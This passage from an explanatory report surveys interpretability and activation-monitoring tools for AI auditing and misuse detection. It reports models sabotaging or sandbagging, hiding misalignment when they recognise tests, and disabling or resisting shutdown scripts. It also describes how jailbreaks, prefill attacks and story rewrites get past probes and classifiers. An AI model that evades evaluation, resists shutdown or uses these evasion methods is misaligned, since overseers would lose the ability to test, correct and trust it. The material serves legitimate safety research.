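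Interpretability tools gave mixed results. Activation oracles worked best, raising detection of a bias against AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. But tools that produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on their own often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to conversation. At other times it followed misleading signals, or observed the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe making mechanistic tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge.

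People and agents can also audit models together. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may be harder to detect. In an auditing game on sandbagging, simple methods based on model internals did not reliably distinguish it from a real lack of ability.

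### Checking the agent's work

Agents reduce the skill needed to get a result, because they can write the code, run the tools and summarise the output for someone who couldn't do any of this alone. That person may still be unable to tell a good result from a bad one.

An agent in Khan and colleagues' study proposed that a first-layer MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its planned experiment would have tested whether the MLP mattered, but not whether it combined information across tokens. Someone who knows that an MLP processes each token position separately would question the claim immediately. Other readers could mistake the report for a sound analysis, because it would describe a hypothesis and an intervention that appeared to support it.

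Automated grading doesn't fully solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the auditing reports, but the grading rules they inherited gave too little credit to evidence from model internals, so two of the researchers had to grade 22 reports by hand and adjust the rules until Claude's grades matched theirs. A real audit has no known answer to adjust the rules against.

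Checking an agent's work can also take a lot of time. Another of Anthropic's 2025 agents, which searched broadly for worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. These studies measure how often agents succeed, not how long a person needs to check their work, so they don't show how much expert time automation saves overall.

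For now, agents shift much of the need for expertise from running the tools to checking the results. One expert can probably supervise many more investigations if the agents leave records that are easy to check. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for human review. A reviewer should at least confirm that an intervention ran successfully and tested the whole claim, and find out which prompts and layers people chose before the agent began.

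## Counting the cost and comparing simpler methods

A budget for an investigation, whether a person or an AI agent runs it, should separate the cost of training the tool, the cost of running it on each input, and the hours people spend on the output. Let $F$ be the one-time cost and $N$ the number of inputs it will serve. Let $c$ be the computing cost per input, $h$ the cost of human time per input, and $p$ the share of inputs that give a useful result. If failures cost as much as successes, then

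$$\text{cost per useful result} = \frac{F/N + c + h}{p}.$$

A developer who wants to screen a million conversations can almost ignore $F$, but someone who wants to explain one strange answer can't, unless somebody else has already trained the tool.

| Tool | One-time cost | Computing per use | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Training a small classifier | One short calculation per activation | Collecting, labelling and cleaning examples |
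| Logit lens | None | One scoring step per activation | Reading lists of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Averaging derivatives over 1,000 prompts | One matrix multiplication and one scoring step per activation | Reading lists of tokens |
| SAE | Training one SAE per location in the model | One pass through the encoder per activation | Checking labels and example texts |
| CLT | About 210 H100-hours (Gemma 2 2B, 2 million features) or 3,844 (Gemma 2 9B, 5 million features) | One backward pass per node traced | A few hours per short prompt |
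| NLA | 576 H100-hours (Gemma-3-27B), plus the warm start | About 500 tokens of text per activation | Reading descriptions and checking them |

An H100-hour is one hour of computing on an H100, a graphics card for data centres. The method's developers estimated the CLT figures by assuming that the cards run at half their theoretical speed. The larger run takes 18 times as many H100-hours as the smaller one because its model, dictionary and training text are all larger. The much larger CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku must have taken far more.

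The NLA figure comes from a run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, or $1.5 \times 24 \times 16 = 576$ GPU-hours, and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This total excludes the warm start.

For some open models, $F$ is zero because researchers have published trained transcoders or NLAs. A developer may also be able to reuse a tool on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs transferred well between such versions, although they didn't study this carefully.

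### The price of a useful trace

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a person "a few hours", even for prompts of only tens of words. If that means three hours, tracing 100 prompts takes 300 hours. If a quarter of those traces give satisfying insight, as the Anthropic team estimated for its own attempts, that yields 25 useful traces, or 12 hours of work for each.

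This assumes that failures take as long as successes, but an operator can sometimes spot a failure early and stop. If the operator could recognise every failure after half an hour, the same 100 prompts would take $25 \times 3 + 75 \times 0.5 = 112.5$ hours, or 4.5 hours per useful trace. Working twice as fast on every prompt instead would only reduce the time to 6 hours per useful trace. So it is well worth checking the replacement score and the other signs of a failing trace before labelling any features.

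The 12-hour estimate is rough. A useful trace takes 8 hours if "a few" means two hours, and 20 if it means five. Both inputs describe the developers' own work, so a newcomer would probably need longer. An agent that drafts the labels could save time. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the few hours include testing the hypothesis by intervention.

Once the CLT is trained, labor is probably the main expense. At an assumed $100 per hour of expert time, a useful trace costs $1,200. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the NLA run of 576 GPU-hours costs about $1,700.

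### The price of reading a transcript

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million output tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Describing only 50 sampled positions takes about 25,000 tokens.

Reading the output is a harder limit than computing it. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read 5 million tokens, and an hour and a quarter to read the 50 descriptions. A language model can search or summarise the full set, but then the operator has to trust that this second model has interpreted the first one's output correctly.

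Sampling saves money at the risk of missing something brief. Suppose that descriptions of only 20 of the 10,000 positions would mention a suspicious theme. The chance that 50 random positions include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{50} \approx 0.10.$$

Choosing which token positions to describe helps more than adding a few random ones. In the auditing contest with the reward-seeking model, for example, the NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. An operator can cheaply describe that token in every turn of a long conversation, then describe the neighbours of any that look interesting.

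If the operator has a specific question, an activation oracle may need less computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA training with PastLens as ways to prepare a model for training as an oracle. PastLens trains the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation. It was often about as good as NLA training and needed less computing. In one test, however, after two or three million PastLens examples, the model ignored the questions and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead.

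### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An interpretability tool is worth the resources it takes only if it does something that a simpler method can't. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had devoted much of its effort to SAEs, published a test of whether they meet this standard. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that mattered to people with no interest in interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals) disguises it.

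They thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less likely to learn these differences. If those features matched the concepts that make a prompt harmful, the restricted probe should generalize better to new jailbreaks.

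The researchers read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 test examples from other datasets with other jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also put harmful text inside harmless requests. In training, they might ask the model how many words the text contained, and in the final test they might ask it to repeat the text in capitals.

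They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

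Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. Ordinary linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations performed only 0.0018 worse on familiar prompts but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a combination of a few simple concepts. Even if it is, the SAE's dictionary also contains features for misleading cues, and a probe can use those.

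SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. They say they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

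Their study covered many more datasets and difficult conditions, such as wrong labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. This is stronger evidence than the harmful-intent test, where the linear probe left little room for improvement.

Marks, whose team had created the auditing contest, objected that such tests don't measure how well an SAE represents concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that relies on a few sensible concepts doesn't necessarily generalize better than one that uses everything. Marks would prefer to test whether people can use SAE features to remove an unwanted influence when they have no labelled data for it. For instance, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender, and an operator can switch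 off the gender features without labelling anybody's gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, but expects there to be harder cases with no such simple alternative.

The objection is fair for the harmful-intent test, but a member of the DeepMind team replied that this test was only one reason the team had changed its mind. Several other applications had also failed, SAEs had many known faults, and most successes were in narrow or contrived settings. The team member added that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a large advance. The team reduced its work on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others.

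Results on steering are more divided. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, lists the paper AxBench, which found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do, and a response arguing that SAEs can do better.

Two studies suggest that paying for a better-scoring SAE may not help. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compares SAEs for trained models with SAEs for models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar scores for reconstruction and for their automatic labels. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so these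 scores can't show that an SAE has found what a trained model learned. The SAE's performance on its intended task is more useful to a buyer.

### Trying the simple methods first

In December 2025 the DeepMind team turned this lesson into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up its earlier aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. It recommended that researchers start with a concrete task and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and linear probes. It advised using or inventing more complicated methods only if these fail.

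The team's main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic used two contrasting prompts to build a steering vector that represents being tested, then subtracted it while the model took the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector, which takes only two runs of the model to create. The researchers partly repaired the evaluation even though they understood very little of how the model recognised tests.

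The 8% may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the vector might also contain something related to misalignment. Steering would then have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. But the choice of vector clearly matters. According to Lindsey's account of the work, several vectors removed every written mention of being tested without making the model blackmail anyone.

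One check is to measure whether steering weakens the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as it did in the NLA tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at nine alignment evaluations from that model's audit, three of which showed clear signs of suspicion without steering. On those three, both the suspicions the model wrote down and those the NLA detected fell steadily as the steering became stronger. This supports the claim that the vectors affect recognition of tests, although it doesn't rule out side effects.

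Sometimes even steering is unnecessary. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. This change already tested the cause, whereas tracing the behaviour through its computation would have required expensive tools for a very large model.

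The explanation for Gemini doesn't cover every model. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instruction. Reading the reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a similar concern about prefill attacks, in which the operator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. These attacks can be very effective now, but a more capable model may notice the trick.

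### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already have a hypothesis about what to look for. SAEs and NLAs don't need one, and their best results come from this advantage.

In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models invent facts. They found some features that were active on the names of people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active on names it couldn't. Steering with these features made models invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, or decline questions they could have answered. A labelled dataset for this distinction would be easy to build now, but nobody had a reason to build one before the features were found. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but a purpose-built dataset is better once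 the researcher knows what to study.

NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a distressed user mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. They saw the same pattern in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The model seemed to have kept representing the user as someone whose first language wasn't English.

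This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A simple check for prompts and answers in different languages might have found them too, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But someone would have had to think of running that check, and the researchers got the idea of looking for mismatched languages from the NLA's output.

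One such success doesn't show how often an operator should expect another. Nobody reports how many transcripts the researchers read without learning anything, so we have no value of $p$ for the budget.

### The case for aiming higher

Judging tools by immediate results could deprive slower research of support. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the DeepMind post. Programmers can look for a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals only a little. A debugger lets them see the program's whole state, and they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding of a network to bring a similar change. It should also help researchers predict when a safety method will stop working on a new kind of model, since a fix that works for unknown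 reasons may fail without warning.

Gao also thinks that progress in this research is measurable. The published circuit for the names task has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues trained small models with very few connections and found circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. That is a day well spent if the explanation is complete, but the researchers had to train special models to get it. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models, but this remains to be shown.

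A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible because a capable model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind. If the aim is only better partial explanations, the disagreement with the pragmatic approach is much smaller. The DeepMind team wants some researchers to continue ambitious work and objects mainly to the number doing it.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a broader argument for studying questions such as what thinking is, even if the answers have no foreseeable use. Venetian glassmakers already made excellent spectacles in 1600, and a budget based on practical needs would have paid for more of them rather than for Galileo to point a telescope at Jupiter. yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, adds that the comparison with simple methods is biased against interpretability research, which has to pay for its tools and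 then compete with methods that have no such overhead. As a result, yogesh argues, the projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not they produce understanding.

These are good reasons for a university or a funder to support work that currently performs worse than linear probes, but much weaker reasons for an operator with a deadline to use what that work produces. The operator needs an answer about one model and has to take on the overhead either way.

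### When each tool is worth its cost

A sensible rule is to pay for a more expensive tool only if the cheaper ones have failed on the question at hand and the answer could change a decision. In practice:

- **Prompting and reading the written reasoning** come first for almost any question about why a model did something. A changed prompt also tests the explanation.
- **A linear probe** is worth building when the property is known, labelled examples are available, and there are many inputs to check.
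- **Steering** is worth trying when two contrasting prompts can express the concept and the question is what happens without it. It needs controls for side effects.
- **A lens** is worth a quick look whenever the weights are available, because it costs so little. A list of nonsense tokens means only that the operator needs another method.
- **An SAE** is worth using to explore a dataset or a model without a clear hypothesis, especially if someone has already trained it. Once the exploration suggests a concept, a probe will usually detect it better.
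- **An NLA** is worth running on selected positions of a puzzling transcript when nobody knows what to ask. Training one makes sense for a developer who will audit the same family of models many times.
- **A CLT and its attribution graphs** are worth the effort when the steps between a short prompt and a particular output matter, and an answer would justify about 12 hours of expert time. If no CLT exists for the model, the answer also has to justify training one.

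## Reporting on a model while it runs

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations during use and raises an alert. It has to find the cases worth investigating among everything the model reads and writes, early enough for somebody to act. Someone who traces a prompt or reads a puzzling transcript, by contrast, has already chosen what to investigate and can spend hours on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

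If a live tool needs more time per token than the model does, the operator has to delay the reply or leave some tokens unchecked. The tool's alerts also go to people who have probably never looked at an activation, such as safety team members deciding whether to stop a reply or suspend an account. They can't do much with a score of 0.93, but they can judge a highlighted passage or a named type of harm.

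Most of the published evidence is about users misusing a model, for example by seeking help with a cyberattack, and much less is about the model itself misbehaving.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful conversations, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of real alerts is

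$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Perfect detection would barely help, since it would add only ten real alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alerts to about 8%.

If a second check of the same quality is applied only to the flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 45% of the remaining alerts are then real, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%.

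This depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If both flag the same harmless security questions as attacks, the second might repeat a fifth of the first one's false alarms. About 2,000 harmless conversations would then still be flagged, and only 4% of the alerts would be real.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per token, per turn or per session. If each turn of a harmless session has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alert, a session of 200 turns has an 18% chance of at least one. A monitor with a very low false-alarm rate per token or per turn can therefore still interrupt many long sessions.

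### A linear probe on every token

The cheapest design applies a linear probe to each token's activation $h_t$ and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = w^{\top} h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

The model has already computed $h_t$, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which reads all layers at once. The paper estimates that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 8 billion per token, some 20,000 times as many. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

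A live probe has to score each token before the exchange is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may go on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because it appears under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how high the probe already scores it:

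$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A low score on a harmless opening now adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange later turns harmful, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

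The bar over $z_t$ means the researchers average the score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and its neighbours score zero, the average is only about 0.6, so a single spike is unlikely to raise an alert. In use, they replace the 16-token average with a running average that requires storing only one number.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe, which did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The test was also limited to exchanges cut to at most 20,000 tokens.

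### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows how badly a probe can do on inputs unlike its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of their probes learned only from short examples. The researchers then tested them on prompts padded with computer code, the harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They also ran a text monitor, a language model that reads the prompt itself, for comparison:

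| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Probe that adds up its highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 1.1% |
| Probe that takes its highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
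| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The first two probes fail on long attacks because averaging dilutes the evidence. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest scores instead solves that problem but gives the probe 900,000 chances to raise a false alarm. As a compromise, the fourth probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average.

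Kramár and colleagues chose this fourth design for their further experiments. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

The chosen probe has a test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These errors are weighted averages in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so they are not the share of prompts each detector gets wrong. This weighting is a sensible way to choose a threshold when attacks are rare, but a detector can miss a quarter of multi-turn attacks and still have a low error. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on harmless questions about security, flagging 6.7% of them compared with 14.1% for Flash.

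The evidence is less clear on whether SAE features make a probe more dependable on new data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor that looks for personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents, and reports that probes on SAE features carried over from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also recommends probes on SAE features when computing is limited. DeepMind's earlier test on harmful intent had found that they carried over worse than other probes, so the answer probably depends on the task. An operator should compare probes with and without SAE features on real traffic.

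### Following a long agent session

An agent session can run for hours and include hundreds of tool calls, most of them harmless. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for such sessions at the company Reflection AI. It reads one layer of the company's model Beam and keeps a small memory of what came earlier:

$$x_t = \phi(h_t), \qquad u_t = \mathrm{minGRU}(x_t, u_{t-1}), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}u_t + b).$$

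The function $\phi$ compresses the activation from 5,120 numbers to 64. The minGRU, a simple recurrent network, combines the 64 numbers with its memory $u_{t-1}$, a list of 128 numbers. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the computation per token stays the same however long the session gets.

Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Most earlier misuse probes were trained with one label per turn or conversation. The researchers compared matched probes trained with each kind of label, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900. For deciding whether a session contained any harm, whole-session labels scored slightly higher than chunk labels, at 0.958 versus 0.947. Detailed labels are therefore worth collecting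 if the monitor has to interrupt the model at the right moment, but not if it only chooses which sessions a person should review.

The same distinction affects the paper's main result. With thresholds that flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, and the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7%. For whole sessions, the difference nearly disappears:

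| Measured on new sessions | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe also had an advantage in this test because a language model following a detailed procedure wrote both the training and test labels. The probe could learn how that procedure treats borderline cases, whereas Kimi K3 received only a prompt with the policy. But some of the probe's flags counted as false alarms may be correct. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

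Alerts usually came early enough to be useful. In 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk, and in another 10% it came before that chunk. It came later in 28% and never in 6%.

The false-alarm rate varied enormously between kinds of input, although the thresholds stayed the same:

| Input | Harmful cases detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
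| Synthetic agent sessions | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Agent sessions from the vendor Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Short security requests from a public benchmark | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | none included | 0.56% |

The 19.3% is very uncertain because the set has few independent harmless sessions. Still, "a 5% false-alarm rate" clearly describes the data used to set the threshold, not what an operator will see. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.56%, most alerts are false if harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and 92.5% of harmful sessions are detected, fewer than 2% of alerts are real.

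Every method also got worse at detection as the text before a chunk got longer. The probe remained the best, but only 29 test sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk, so its accuracy at that length is uncertain.

To measure speed, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics cards and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the cards, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth card cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary. But that setup needs 25% more hardware, so output per card falls by about 20%. Sharing a card is the better choice unless the extra delay matters a lot.

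The probe can highlight the tokens where its score crossed the threshold. In one session, a user described destroying a company's billing data as routine offboarding. The probe highlighted the request, the model's reasoning and the command that followed, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them. A reviewer can see from the highlighted command what is about to happen, but the score comes with no explanation.

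### Passing suspicious cases to a costlier detector

A cascade runs a probe on every prompt and runs a language model, which takes more compute, only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. A prompt that scores below $\tau_1$ passes, one that scores above $\tau_2$ raises an alert, and anything in between goes to the language model.

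The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone. One version beat Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. That saving is clear, but the error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

Anthropic's cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes on every exchange whose probe score exceeds a single threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores:

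$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The first threshold needs to be low because a harmful exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the classifier. A low threshold is acceptable because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing but doesn't block anybody.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a Haiku-sized classifier that reads every exchange. An earlier generation of these classifiers increased the model's computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of queries.

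The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. But it doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. Out of a million queries, the system would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the invented example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

The researchers have some evidence that the two stages make different errors. On attempts to get harmful information, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two text classifiers. This supports pairing a detector that reads activations with one that reads text. But the probe and the Haiku classifier learned from similar data, so an operator shouldn't expect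 the full improvement that independent errors would give.

People paid to find weaknesses tested the system for about 1,700 hours, and it had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

A developer can also ask the monitored model whether the conversation was harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has done this since June 2026. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude writes an assessment. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, how urgently a person should look at the conversation, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence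 explanation. Reviewers can use this assessment much more easily than a probe's score.

The method takes little extra computation because the model still has its intermediate results for the conversation in memory and doesn't need to process the text again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) reports that it adds less than 2% to the model's computing, which is still far more than a linear probe requires.

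On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any harm that both missed. Reflection AI's probe detected 80% of harmful sessions at about the same false-alarm rate. The two tests used different models, harms and labels, so the similar numbers don't mean that the methods are equally good.

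Self-assessment seems to handle unfamiliar harms better than a probe would, since a probe learns only the categories in its training labels. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing category hardly fell. The method also works better in larger models. In a test of four model sizes at a 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

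Self-assessment works less well for blocking harm as it happens. When Anthropic used it this way, the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 79% to 54%. The company therefore runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

Grouping flags also helps with the problem of rare cases. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of raising a flag, an account with five harmless conversations in a day has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of three or more flags. The errors won't be independent, because someone who teaches computer security may ask five questions that all look suspicious. But grouping can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. In one case, it uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

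### Summaries of turns and descriptions in words

An SAE can show features that nobody thought to train a probe for, but it produces far too many to read live. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson tested a way to shorten its output. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an SAE to rebuild that average. If 50 features are active for each input, a 500-token turn gives 25,000 feature strengths with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one.

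They trained both kinds on the middle layer of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is the kind of summary a reviewer could use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the features on a larger set of turns and preferred the turn-averaged ones as a full description 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the text. The results are preliminary and don't include tests of detection, false alarms or speed.

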